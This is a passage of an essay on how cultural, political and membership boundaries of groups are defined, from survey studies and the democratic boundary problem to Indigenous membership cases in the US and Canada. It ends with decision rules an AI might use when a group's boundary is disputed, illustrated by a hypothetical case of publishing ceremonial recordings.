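Taras and colleagues found that only about 16–21% of the variation in work values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. Occupation often explained more of the variation than country did. Seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, though they explained less of the variation in masculinity than country did. The researchers suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a Shanghai lawyer than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They add that this does not extend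 to language, food or traditions.

The researchers also used a statistical method that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. It found four clusters for individualism, mostly divided by wealth, and seven or eight for the other dimensions. This is the closest that research on values comes to deriving boundaries from data alone. But the researchers supplied the four dimensions and the list of attributes that could explain the clusters. The clusters also differ between dimensions, so one person could share a culture of individualism with one set of people and a culture of power distance with another.

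Each data point behind the 80% figure is the average of a sample, such as a class of students or a firm's managers, so the figure measures how much samples from the same country differ. That partly reflects whom each study happened to recruit. Taras and colleagues also merged some countries for lack of data, for instance treating all the Arab countries as one unit, which counts some differences between countries as differences within one. On the other hand, averaging hides differences among individuals. When Hofstede analysed individual answers to his own survey, country of residence accounted for only 4.2% of the variation.

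Other researchers have found that countries matter more. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared people of different genders, ages, incomes, levels of education, religions and countries on 22 topics. Two groups had, on average, 93% of their responses in common, but countries differed from each other more than the other groups did. This challenges the idea that class divides people more than nationality does.

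Religion is a natural alternative to country for drawing cultural boundaries, since the big religions cross borders and are older than most states. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, used answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries to the World Values Survey, a large international poll. People who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike than people who did not, both within a country and across borders. This held even after the researchers removed questions about religion, and it also applied to people without a religion. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* with two of the researchers, White gives the example of practising Buddhists in Thailand and China, who share some cultural traits despite differences in language and ethnicity.

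Even so, White and colleagues found that country predicted people's answers better than religion did. Norenzayan says in the interview that the differences between countries were "much larger". So a Thai Buddhist belongs to at least two groups that show up in the data. An AI could not infer from the larger differences between countries on this survey that the Thai state should speak for Thai Buddhists.

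### Small differences that add up

Although people within a country differ so much, their answers to many survey questions make it easy to tell which of two countries they come from. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a machine-learning model to tell Americans from people in one other country, using their answers to as many as 189 questions in the World Values Survey. They repeated this for 59 countries, and the model was right 95.5% of the time on average, where guessing would be right half the time. For China, the average was 97.8%. With only ten questions about values, the model could tell Americans from Japanese people 73% of the time, Americans from Chinese people 75%, and Japanese from Chinese people 82%.

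These results are compatible with a low share of variation between countries. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. Nationality then accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, close to Hofstede's figure, and someone who guesses nationality from the answer will be right 60% of the time. With 101 such questions and independent answers, someone who guesses from the majority of each person's answers will be right about 98% of the time. Real answers are not independent, so a real survey would need more questions to reach the same accuracy, but many small differences together can still indicate a person's nationality when each answer reveals little about it.

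Liew and colleagues had to give the model each person's country during training. Their success shows that people's answers differ clearly by nationality, but not that nationality is the main division among people. A model trained on the same answers might also learn to distinguish nurses from farmers.

The results also depend on the questions. In about half of the American comparisons, the most useful question was whether the person had signed a petition. For China, it was most often whether the person believed in God. Partly for this reason, China came out closer to Spain and Sweden than to Malaysia, where nearly a quarter of the residents are ethnically Chinese. An AI that used these distances to tell a Malaysian Chinese family which culture they belonged to would probably surprise them.

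### Measuring the distance between named groups

A common measure of how far apart two cultures are is the cultural fixation index, which Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, adapted from genetics and applied to the World Values Survey. Geneticists use the original index to measure how much the frequencies of genes in different populations depart from what one would expect if everyone mated at random. The cultural version makes the same comparison for beliefs and habits, with people learning from everyone else in place of random mating. For a single question,

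index = variation between groups ÷ total variation

Cultural FST is 0 if the groups give the same mix of answers to a question, and 1 if everyone agrees within each group but the groups disagree. For two equally large groups, it is 0.04 if 60% of one and 40% of the other say yes, and 0.64 if the figures are 90% and 10%. Researchers average over many questions to get an overall distance.

The index seems to track differences that matter to people. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes research on four herding peoples in Kenya, in which groups that were further apart on the index cooperated less. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* applies the index to more than 260,000 people in 95 countries, grouping them by region, ethnicity, religion, education and income.

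But the index can only compare groups that someone has already named. Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues compute it for "specified groups" in *Religion and global cultural diversity*, using both countries and more than 2,000 districts within them. The choice of groups can greatly change the result. Suppose two valleys each contain a hundred herders and a hundred farmers, and in both valleys 90% of the herders and 10% of the farmers think pasture should be common land. The index is 0 if we compare the valleys and 0.64 if we compare the occupations.

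An algorithm that searches every grouping for the highest index needs a further rule about which groups to consider, as did the search for the boundary with the least leakage. Without such a rule, for the question about pasture, it could put everyone who said yes in one group and everyone who said no in the other. That grouping gets a perfect score of 1, as does putting each person in a group alone, but neither identifies a culture.

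Barth's account of the Pathans of Swat suggests that the distance between two groups cannot show whether they are separate peoples either. That distance also depends on the choice of survey questions. According to *Religion and global cultural diversity*, countries differ five to ten times more in how important people consider religion than in how important they consider family, politics or work. Two peoples might therefore look far apart in a survey about faith but almost identical in one about family life.

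### Countries as stand-ins for cultures in AI research

AI researchers give these surveys to language models and compare the answers with national averages to measure "cultural alignment", or how closely a model's answers match those of people from a given culture. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. When they did not specify a culture, most of the models came closest to the United States. When they told the models to answer as people from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States would, seven of the eight moved closer to the target, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though a Chinese company had made two of them.

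*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) examines that last result. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 stayed close to American answers and did not match Chinese ones, even when the researchers wrote to them in Chinese and told them to answer as Chinese people. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could match either country's answers acceptably when given the right language and instructions.

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) places five models on a map of countries' values. Without instructions about culture, all five fell in one small region of the map, far from many countries. Naming a country in the instructions brought every model closer to that country, though a gap remained. For four of the five, instructions optimised by software worked better than instructions written by people.

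These results are good evidence that the models had a default outlook, and that it was nearer to some national averages than to others. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so the yardstick matters more than the scores. All three works treat a country as a culture, and a different grouping could change what the same answers mean. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of manual workers and professionals, with these average scores for power distance:

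| | Workers | Professionals | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Country B | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Both countries | 75 | 35 | 55 |

A language model that scores 38 is closer to Country A than to Country B, so a researcher who compares countries will report that it aligns with A, while one who compares occupations will report that it aligns much more closely with professionals. The model most resembles the professionals of Country B. If the researcher then instructs it to answer like someone from B and its score rises to 60, it will match B's average but be 20 points away from each of B's two occupational groups.

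The example exaggerates the effect of occupation, but the problem is real if Taras and colleagues are even roughly right. They found that individualism rises with wealth, so a model that looks American may partly resemble prosperous people anywhere. Researchers could test this by comparing each model with nurses, farmers and lawyers from many countries, or with Buddhists and Catholics. White's results suggest that religion would make a noticeable difference but countries would still matter, so replacing countries with religions would not by itself be an improvement.

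An AI that used country profiles to judge what people would consider an intrusion would treat the parents of Frieda Yoder, the Amish girl in the Wisconsin case, as average Americans. It would do better if it knew the family was Amish, but a national survey of two thousand Americans would include only about two Amish people, too few for a reliable Amish average.

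## Who decides who belongs

When surveys and friendship networks leave a group's membership open, a vote by the members can't settle it, because someone must first decide who gets a ballot, and that decision already determines who counts as a member.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) quotes him calling it "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory", because a group must exist before it can vote. Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, had made the point more bluntly in the 1950s about President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine that peoples should determine their own future. Letting the people decide seemed reasonable, Jennings wrote, but "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

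Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón (2009), in *Outer edges and inner edges*, ask in what sense a majority's decisions are democratic if nobody has democratically settled who it is a majority of. They call this problem an enduring embarrassment for democratic theory. Anyone who wants an AI to respect the boundaries of groups will face the same problem. Davidad expected people to help draw up the AI's inventory of what exists, but they can't vote on which groups to include until they know who has a vote.

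### One vote, three results

Suppose a town of 100 adults belongs to a region of 500. Everyone in the region votes on whether the town should secede.

| Electorate | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One street in the town (10 people) | 1 | 9 | Stay |
| The town (100 people) | 60 | 40 | Leave |
| The region (500 people) | 180 | 320 | Stay |

All three rows count the same ballots, and nobody has made a mistake.

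The region could hold another vote on which electorate should decide, but that vote would also need an electorate. If people back whichever electorate gives them the result they want, the 180 supporters of secession will choose the town and the 320 opponents will choose the region. The region then wins by 320 to 180 if everyone can vote, and the town wins by 60 to 40 if only its residents can.

Another idea is to let any group leave if most of its members want to. The town may then leave the region, but by the same rule the street may leave the town and stay in the region. The remaining ninety townspeople still favour secession, by 59 to 31. The one person on the street who voted for secession can then ask to take their house and garden out of the region. People usually stop this process by arguing that a street is too small to run a water supply, or that an old charter names the town. These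 may be good reasons, but they depend on a view of what a political unit is for, which can't be settled by counting votes.

Someone who could freely choose who votes could get almost any result. For example, an electorate of all 180 supporters of secession and 179 of its opponents would have a majority for secession, and those 359 people would be more than 70% of the region.

### Ireland, 1918 to 1921

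Ireland went through something very similar. In the UK general election of December 1918, Sinn Féin, which wanted an independent republic, won 73 of the 105 Irish seats, about a tenth of the House of Commons. In the six north-eastern counties that later became Northern Ireland, unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, won 23 of 30 seats. But two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had Catholic majorities who mostly supported Irish nationalism.

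Everyone could therefore appeal to a majority somewhere. Republicans could point to one across the whole island, unionists to one in the north-east, and nationalists in Tyrone to one in their own county. The choice of six counties was also deliberate. The historic province of Ulster has nine, but Protestants made up only about 56% of its population, and unionist leaders preferred a smaller territory where Protestants made up about two thirds.

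The British Parliament divided Ireland by an act of 1920, without a referendum. After a war of independence, the Anglo-Irish Treaty of December 1921 provided for a commission to redraw the border according to "the wishes of the inhabitants", as far as economic and geographic conditions allowed. The negotiators did not specify whether to count those wishes by county, by parish or across the whole of Northern Ireland. In 1925 the governments involved shelved the commission's report and left the border where it was.

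In 1921, an AI could have known every Irish voter's wishes and still not have known where to draw the border, because the negotiators' clause didn't specify the geographic unit by which to count those wishes. But it could have told the negotiators that the unit was missing.

### A vote for everyone affected

Some theorists think Whelan gave up too soon. Song argues that his reasoning became circular only because he treated democracy as just a procedure. If democracy also rests on values such as equality, those values may help show who should have a vote. Arrhenius, in another article called *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, similarly distinguishes democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method of making decisions. The ideal might imply who the voters should be, even though the method needs voters before it can start.

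The alternative is to let each society define its people however it likes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted this even for societies that exclude people by race or sex. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that Britain would then count as a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. That seems a good reason to look for a principle for deciding who belongs.

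One popular principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin noticed that this covers many more people than it seems to. Suppose the town has a reservoir. Whether secession affects farmers downstream depends on what the town then does with the water, which depends on who votes there and what proposals they get to vote on. So we can't identify the affected people until we know the decision, which itself depends on who votes. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

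The all-affected principle also has gaps. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether it covers every interest or only especially important ones, whether a possible effect is enough to count, and whether it applies to firms and families too.

One could give people more votes when they have more at stake. The region outside the town voted 280 to 120 against secession. If each townsperson's vote counts w times as much as an outsider's, secession wins when

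60w + 120 > 40w + 280

that is, when w is greater than 8. This gives the argument a definite form, but someone still has to decide whether living in the town gives a person more than eight times as much at stake as living elsewhere in the region. An AI could estimate what each person would gain or lose in money. It would need a moral view to compare that with a townsperson's wish to live under a government of their own.

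For an AI system used worldwide, the principle would give nearly everyone on Earth a say in how the system behaves. This may be attractive when deciding whether to release the system at all. But it doesn't help locate a particular group such as Rosa's bakery, because giving the whole world a vote on the bakery leaves no distinction between its members and outsiders.

### A vote for everyone coerced

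The political theorist Arash Abizadeh proposes a narrower test: people should have a say over power that coerces them. Under this test, foreigners who live under a state's laws get a vote, and citizens abroad who don't live under those laws lose theirs. Abizadeh also argues that a border coerces the people it keeps out, so a state's citizens have no right to control the border without giving outsiders a say.

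All 500 people live under the region's laws, so the test seems at first to favour the region over the town. But opponents of secession can't complain of those laws in the way the town's majority can. And if the town leaves and puts guards on the road, it will coerce people who used to drive in freely.

Most of what an AI does coerces nobody, even when it affects someone, as a chatbot's bad advice can. But an AI that protects a boundary may well use force or something close to it, for instance by locking a farmer out of the pasture that the Basseri nomads use in March. Abizadeh's principle then gives the farmer a claim to help decide where the pasture ends. So the more effectively an AI guards a group's boundary, the stronger the case for letting outsiders vote on where that boundary lies.

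The principle depends on what counts as coercion, which its supporters need to settle separately. David Miller, another political theorist, replied to Abizadeh in 2010 that immigration controls do not generally coerce. In Miller's view, a state that refuses someone entry takes away one option and leaves many others, while coercion forces a person towards a particular course of action. An AI that refuses to open a bank account for a man without papers raises the same question. Miller's description seems right if the man can easily go to another bank, but it is much less convincing if every bank uses the same AI.

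### Starting from existing states and peoples

Miller would rather start from nations. He thinks democracy works best among people who identify with one another and trust one another enough to accept losing a vote. Song prefers states to nations, but she also thinks democracy needs a fairly stable group. If the electorate changed with every issue, voters would have little time to develop solidarity or hold a representative to account. A state protects people's equal rights, gives them a place to develop solidarity, and makes clear who represents whom. Song also rejects a single worldwide electorate under a world state.

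This is the easiest proposal to put into practice, because states already have electoral rolls, courts and maps. The argument about trust is also a serious objection to the other two principles. A farmer in one country, a driver in another and a shareholder in a third may all have a stake in the same decision, but they share no parliament, newspaper or history of compromise.

But it doesn't settle the secession. Song gives good reasons for people to live in *a* state, but these apply equally to the region as it is and to a town that has become a state. Favouring the region requires the further claim that existing borders deserve respect because they exist, which the town's majority rejects. Miller's version could favour either side, depending on whether the townspeople are a nation. In Ireland, republicans held that the island was one nation and many unionists held that it was two.

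A global AI that followed this proposal would apply each state's rules within that state's territory, so it would treat the same person as a member of a group on one side of a border and as an outsider on the other. Where two governments claim the same territory, the AI's developers would have to choose which claim to recognise, so a company would be making foreign policy. The proposal also offers little to religions, families and peoples spread across several states.

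### Three rulings on membership

Courts and tribunals have had to rule on membership while theorists argue about it. Judges in three well-known cases took quite different approaches.

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man in 1941. An ordinance the Pueblo's council had passed two years earlier gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the Pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa. As non-members they could not vote in its elections, and they had no right to stay in the family home after she died.

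She and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 federal law that requires tribal governments to give people equal protection. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against them by seven to one. The justices held that Congress had not authorised such lawsuits in federal court, partly because a tribe's power to define its own membership is central to its existence as a separate political community. They did not rule on whether the ordinance was fair.

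Sandra Lovelace's case went the other way. She was born a Maliseet and grew up on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick. When she married a white man in 1970, she lost her legal status as an Indian under Canada's Indian Act, though a man who married a white woman would have kept his. After her marriage ended, she wanted to live on the reserve again. She complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors whether states comply with the main treaty on civil and political rights.

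In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Sandra Lovelace's right to enjoy her culture with other members of her group. It reasoned that someone who was born and raised on a reserve, has kept ties with the community and wants to maintain them must normally count as belonging to it. This comes closest to the causal view, because the committee looked at her life instead of the register. But the committee also relied on a rule that such ties count, and on her own wish to belong.

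The Martinez children would probably have qualified for membership under the Lovelace test. But Martinez was challenging a rule made by her own people's council, while Lovelace was challenging one made by the parliament of a state that had taken control of her people's membership. Someone could consistently agree with both rulings by holding that outsiders should neither decide who belongs to a people nor overrule the people's own decision, though this would leave the Martinez children excluded.

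The third case concerned the Jews' Free School in London, which had more applicants than places and gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. Orthodox authorities consider a child Jewish if the mother is. One applicant, known as M, practised Judaism, and his father was Jewish by birth. His mother had converted from Catholicism in a non-Orthodox synagogue, so the office did not recognise her conversion and the school turned M away. A child of non-believers could get priority if the mother's family was Jewish by the office's standard.

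In December 2009, the UK Supreme Court held by five to four that this was direct racial discrimination, because the school was choosing children by their ethnic descent. The majority stressed that nobody had acted from racist motives, and they did not claim to decide who is a Jew. But the school then had to adopt a test of religious practice, such as attendance at synagogue, and some of the dissenting judges objected that this imposed a non-Jewish idea of what makes someone Jewish. The court had left the religious definition alone, but the school could no longer use it to choose pupils, which was what mattered for M.

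An AI trained on these rulings would find at least three legal answers to the question of who decides membership. In *Martinez*, the group's government decides. In *Lovelace*, lived ties can override the official list. In the school's case, the group may define itself as it likes, but it may not use some of those definitions to allocate state-funded school places.

### What the treaties leave open

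International law on indigenous peoples gives a lot of weight to how people see themselves. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, adopted in 1989, makes self-identification as indigenous or tribal "a fundamental criterion" for determining which groups it covers. It also refers to other criteria, such as descent from a country's inhabitants before colonisation. A people that identifies as indigenous has a strong claim to the convention's protection, but the self-identification criterion applies to groups, so a person who identifies with that people is not necessarily one of its members.

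Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives indigenous peoples the right to determine their own membership in accordance with their customs and traditions. Article 9 gives indigenous peoples and individuals the right to belong to an indigenous community in accordance with its customs, and forbids discrimination in the exercise of that right. Under Article 44, men and women hold all the declaration's rights equally.

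In the Martinez case, the Pueblo could have cited Article 33, and the Martinez family could have cited Articles 9 and 44. The declaration protects both the group's choice and the individual's equality without ranking them, which was perhaps the only way to get it adopted. An AI instructed to follow the declaration would have to rank them itself.

### Canada's register in 2026

Canada has been trying to reform the register since Lovelace won. In 1985 Parliament restored status to many women who had lost it by marrying, but the same amendments introduced the second-generation cut-off. After two generations in a row in which one parent isn't entitled to status, the third generation isn't entitled either.

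Indigenous Services Canada's *Reference Guide* (2026) illustrates this with a family in which the grandfather has status and the grandmother does not. The law sorts their three children into two categories. People in category 6(1) can pass on status regardless of who the other parent is. People in category 6(2) have the same benefits but can pass on status only if the other parent is also entitled to it.

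| Child of this couple | Category | Other parent of the grandchild | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1981 | 6(1) | 6(1) | 6(1) |
| Born 1983 | 6(1) | No status | 6(2) |
| Born 1987 | 6(2) | No status | No status |

The last two grandchildren have the same grandparents, and each has one parent without status. Only one grandchild has status, because the other's parent was born after the new rules took effect in April 1985. Someone studying the family's friendships, language or customs would not find this difference. At the end of 2025, almost 30% of registered people could not pass on their status without a partner who was also entitled to it.

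Grace Blake, a Gwichya Gwich'in delegate at the Dene National Assembly, said that children without status may miss out on health coverage, money for school and treaty recognition (Bulowski, 2026, *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals’ hands*). They may also be left off the band list, the official list of a First Nation's members.

A reform is under way but has stalled. The Canadian government introduced Bill S-2 in May 2025 to address a narrower problem, the status of descendants of people who had given up their own status under an old procedure called enfranchisement. Senators then added a one-parent rule, and the Senate passed the bill that December. The Senate of Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)* (2025) would require a person to have "at least one parent" entitled to status, starting a year after the bill became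 law.

The House of Commons has not passed the amended bill. Liberal members of the committee studying it voted on 22 October 2026 not to move on to a detailed review, according to *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), a news release from the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which supports the bill. The bill was still before the committee on 9 November (Anishinabek News, *Anishinabek Nation concerned about upcoming proposed federal and provincial legislation*, 2026). The minister, Mandy Gull-Masty, agrees that the cut-off must end but wants to look beyond the Indian Act. In July she promised to push for separate legislation by the end of the year (Murray, *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation*, 2026).

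In *Nicholas v. Attorney General*, British Columbia's supreme court ordered a remedy for families with a history of enfranchisement. It took effect on 13 June 2026. Indigenous Services Canada explains in *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)* that the remedy covers only people with a sufficient connection to British Columbia, and that the department is holding everyone else's applications. Two cousins with the same enfranchised grandfather can therefore get different results on their applications because one has ties to Vancouver and the other to Winnipeg.

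### A vote on the voters

Status and membership of a First Nation are separate. Some First Nations control their own membership lists, but Indigenous Services Canada's *The Collaborative Process on the Second-Generation Cut-off and Section 10 Voting Thresholds* confirms that none currently decides who is eligible for status. To take control of its list under section 10 of the Indian Act, a First Nation must win a "double majority", which means that more than half of its eligible voters take part and more than half of those taking part vote in favour.

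This produces a real case of the boundary problem. Suppose a First Nation with 1,000 eligible voters votes on whether to take control of its membership. If 520 take part and 300 vote in favour, the proposal passes. But suppose the one-parent rule comes into force before the vote and adds 200 adults to the list, many of whom live far away. If 50 of them vote, turnout is 570 out of 1,200, or 47.5%, which is too low for the proposal to pass even if all 50 vote in favour. The date of the vote therefore determines who can vote, and so whether the First Nation gains control of its membership.

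The government is considering the two reforms together for this reason. According to Indigenous Services Canada, the one-parent rule could entitle around 170,000 more people to status in the near term and between 304,000 and 438,000 by 2066. An expert committee also reviewed proposals to change the voting threshold. One of its seven members thought a simple majority would be legally viable as a reform on its own, four thought it wouldn't be, and two gave no assessment. Members worried that a few voters could change the membership of a whole community. They also pointed out that a simple majority would be another voting rule imposed by Ottawa.

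Five of the review's seven members thought transferring control to First Nations would be viable. The review also considered the most measurable tests, a person's share of indigenous ancestry or a DNA test. Five members rejected this as a national rule. Two thought it might be viable if a First Nation chose it, and one of them, Morales, added that such a choice could be protected by the UN declaration and still reproduce colonial thinking. The Anishinabek Nation, which represents First Nations in Ontario, noted that DNA can confirm a biological relationship but not whether someone belongs. An AI with everyone's genome could determine who is related to whom, but this would not resolve the disagreement over membership.

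### Who speaks for the group

Almost everyone in the Canadian dispute says that First Nations should decide, but they disagree about what would show that First Nations have decided. The Saskatchewan radio station CJME reported that chiefs at a special meeting of the Assembly of First Nations supported the Senate's amendments by consensus and asked for money to cover the costs. According to *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law* (Passafiume, 2026), Senator Paul Prosper, who proposed the amendments, says some 500 First Nations support them. The minister called the chiefs' vote a strong signal but said the government would not make the change without broad consultation.

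The minister's caution has some merit, since chiefs answer to the people who are already members and a new rule would bring in many others. But the people the cut-off excludes have been waiting for decades, and consultation can delay a decision indefinitely. An AI that had to find out what First Nations want could count chiefs' resolutions, survey registered people or try to reach the descendants who have lost status, and each method would give the final say to a different group.

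Self-identification therefore doesn't end the dispute, though it rules out some bad answers. A state needs a strong justification for telling a people it doesn't exist, or for defining its members for a century without asking them. But when membership brings money, land or votes, a person's own word is rarely enough. Suppose a lakeside community of 300 adults is voting on a mine, and 400 people in a distant city sincerely identify with it. If self-identification is enough, those 400 can approve the mine even if everyone who lives beside it objects. If the community has to accept newcomers first, someone must decide on its behalf whom to accept.

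People can also agree on who belongs to a community and still disagree about who speaks for it. Several elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en, a people in British Columbia, signed agreements with the company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline, while hereditary chiefs opposed it. The elected councils take their form from the Indian Act, while the hereditary chiefs are part of a much older system of houses and clans. An AI seeking permission from the Wet'suwet'en would have had to choose which system to ask.

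### Edges that are settled enough

Not every boundary is in dispute. A boundary is settled enough to use when every seriously proposed electorate would put it in the same place. If the street, the town and the region had all voted nine to one against secession, for example, nobody would need to decide which of them counted as the people.

Many boundaries pass this test. Portugal and Spain agreed on most of their border in 1297 and have largely kept to it. They still disagree about Olivenza, a town that Spain has held since 1801 and that Portugal has never formally given up. Because that dispute concerns only one town, an AI could treat the rest of the border as settled without taking a side on Olivenza.

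A group's central members are often just as easy to identify. Everyone in the Martinez case agreed that Julia Martinez belonged to the Pueblo, and they disagreed only about whether her children did. Canada's amended bill would add people to the register but remove only those who asked to leave. Nearly everyone who already has status would therefore keep it, so an AI could treat those people as registered without predicting what Parliament will do.

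Many decisions don't need an exact boundary. A town can use the electoral roll and a list of addresses to warn its residents about a burst water main, and warning a few people who have moved away does no harm. But the same roll would be a poor basis for deciding who may stay in the town.

There is also a case for leaving old boundaries alone even when their origins were bad. In 1964, African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited at independence, although colonial powers had drawn most of them with little regard for the people who lived there. The governments feared that reopening one border would lead to disputes over all the others. The Somali and Moroccan governments objected to this political judgement, but an AI that relied on it would at least be following a decision made by most of the governments concerned.

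A boundary can look settled because the people who dispute it have no way to be heard. In 1970, Canadian officials had a clear statute, a complete register and decades of practice to support their conclusion that Sandra Lovelace was no longer an Indian. An AI that consulted the law, the officials and the list of members would have found no disagreement, because the rule had already taken the people who disagreed off the list. Checking whether a boundary is settled requires asking the people just outside it as well as those inside.

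## What an AI could do when a boundary is disputed

An AI sometimes has to respond to a request while people still disagree about who belongs to a group and who speaks for it. The rules it might follow would lead it to respond differently.

A hypothetical community has 300 members in its home valley and 3,000 in cities abroad. In the 1970s, one member recorded forty hours of its ceremonies. His daughter, who has emigrated, inherited the tapes and the copyright. A company now asks an AI agent to publish the recordings online, and the daughter agrees. The valley's council of elders refuses, because some of the songs are only for initiated members. An assembly of members abroad votes in favour, because their children have no other way to hear the songs.

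The AI could draw the boundary around the daughter's property, the community the council governs, or the scattered people the assembly represents.

| Rule | Should the AI publish? |
|---|---|
| Follow current law | Yes, if the daughter really owns the copyright |
| Act only if every candidate boundary permits it | No |
| Weight the candidates | Depends on the weights |
| Ask the people concerned through a consent protocol | Depends on whom it asks and what it offers |
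| Use a list of protected entities that people drew up beforehand | Depends on the list |

### Following the law

An AI that matched legally protected boundaries, as the commenter on davidad's exchange suggested, would answer quickly. Copyright in a recording usually first belongs to whoever made it, and the community whose ceremony they recorded may have no claim. The daughter can therefore know in advance what she may do with the tapes, and the council can go to court if it thinks she is wrong.

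Here legislators have already made the political choice. They recognise owners of recordings but, in most places, not owners of ceremonies. The law is slowly changing. A May 2024 treaty, which the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (EMRIP) discusses in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), requires states to make some patent applicants disclose which people supplied the traditional knowledge behind an invention. This could help a community whose knowledge of a medicinal plant ends up in a patent, but the treaty doesn't cover songs.

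The company can game this rule by buying the copyright from the daughter and giving itself permission, without inventing a group or capturing a council. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for its language data. Te Hiku could refuse because it controlled its recordings, but the elders in the valley lack that control.

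If the AI follows the law, a community can still change, but it may have to wait for parliaments and courts to recognize the change. Copyright also expires. After that, the AI might not need anyone's permission, and could publish the initiation songs even if the daughter, the council and the assembly all objected.

### Requiring every candidate's permission

A more cautious AI would publish only if all three candidates agreed. The best reason for this is that nobody can withdraw a recording once people have copied it, whereas the AI can reverse a refusal later. But refusing can also be irreversible. Old tapes decay, and if the elders won't let anyone copy them, the songs may be lost before the dispute is settled.

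Whoever decides which candidates count holds the power under this rule. Suppose each body approves a harmless request nine times in ten, independently of the others. Three bodies will all approve it 73% of the time, ten bodies 35%, and thirty bodies 4%. A rival publisher could also block the project by setting up a "Society of Valley Singers" with a website and a letter of objection. To ignore the objection, the AI would have to judge that the society isn't part of the community, and it adopted the rule to avoid such judgements.

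This rule is the most likely to prevent a group from changing. If younger people in the valley wanted to open initiation to women, or to replace the council with an elected one, the AI couldn't help them without the council's permission.

The rule also limits how far the AI can protect a disputed boundary. The council can veto the AI's help with uploading the tapes, but if the daughter starts uploading them herself, the AI can't stop her, because that would cross her own boundary without her agreement.

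### Weighting the candidates

The AI could instead give each candidate i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and a violation vᵢ that runs from 0 if the candidate accepts the crossing to 1 if it refuses. The total is

violation score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

and the AI publishes if the score is below 0.5. Here are two sets of weights:

| Candidate | Violation | First weights | Second weights |
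|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Council of elders | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Assembly abroad | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Violation score** | | **0.3** | **0.6** |

The AI publishes under the first set of weights and refuses under the second, although nobody has changed their mind. Only the council objects, so the score is the council's weight, and whoever chose that weight beforehand has decided the dispute.

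The commenter who wanted to protect friendships hoped for a metric that would let people measure the weights instead of choosing them. Markov blankets can't provide one, since they exist at every scale. *Open Questions In Collective Agency* (Hallgren, 2025) considers "effective information", the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's measure of how strongly a system's present state determines its next one. The real agent would be at the scale where this is highest. But the analyst needs to know which scales to compare before starting, and how likely every possible change is at every scale.

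Even if someone had those figures for the valley, it would be odd to use them as weights. A council that always votes the same way would probably get more weight than an assembly that argues and changes its mind, but predictability is a poor reason to let a group decide who may hear a song.

Someone might also read the weights as probabilities that each candidate is the right one. This makes sense when the parties disagree about a fact, such as whether the father sold the copyright before he died. But the daughter, the elders and the emigrants could agree on every fact and still disagree about whose permission should matter. The weights would then be probabilities that a moral view is correct, and each side would assign its own.

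Equal weights are easy to game, even though they look neutral. With one refusal among three candidates, the score is 0.33 and the AI publishes. If the elders' supporters set up two more councils that also refuse, the score rises to 3/5, or 0.6. If the emigrants then set up two more assemblies that don't refuse, it falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. Weighting by population would prevent this, but the valley would have a weight of about 0.09 and the members abroad 0.91, so the elders would lose every dispute with the emigrants.

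Weighting does not have to treat a group as fixed, since someone can update the weights as people move or form new bodies. An AI could also use the weights only to tell the company that the answer changes when the council's weight passes 0.5, and leave people to argue about that number.

### Asking permission

The rules so far assume each party's answer is already known. A consent protocol specifies how to get an answer and what the answer allows. Davidad's example of the surgeon and the tumour shows why an AI needs one. Without a consent protocol, he wrote, "there would be nothing these people could do" to stop the AI from blocking an operation the patient wants.

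To apply the exception "unless the patient agrees", the AI has to know who may agree, what the permission covers, and whether it still holds when the operation starts. A parent usually decides for a small child, for example, and permission to remove a tumour doesn't cover removing a healthy kidney.

Communities also sometimes want outsiders to cross their boundaries. The elders might invite archivists to the valley to copy other tapes before they decay. An AI that protected the boundary but could not record the invitation would treat the archivists as thieves.

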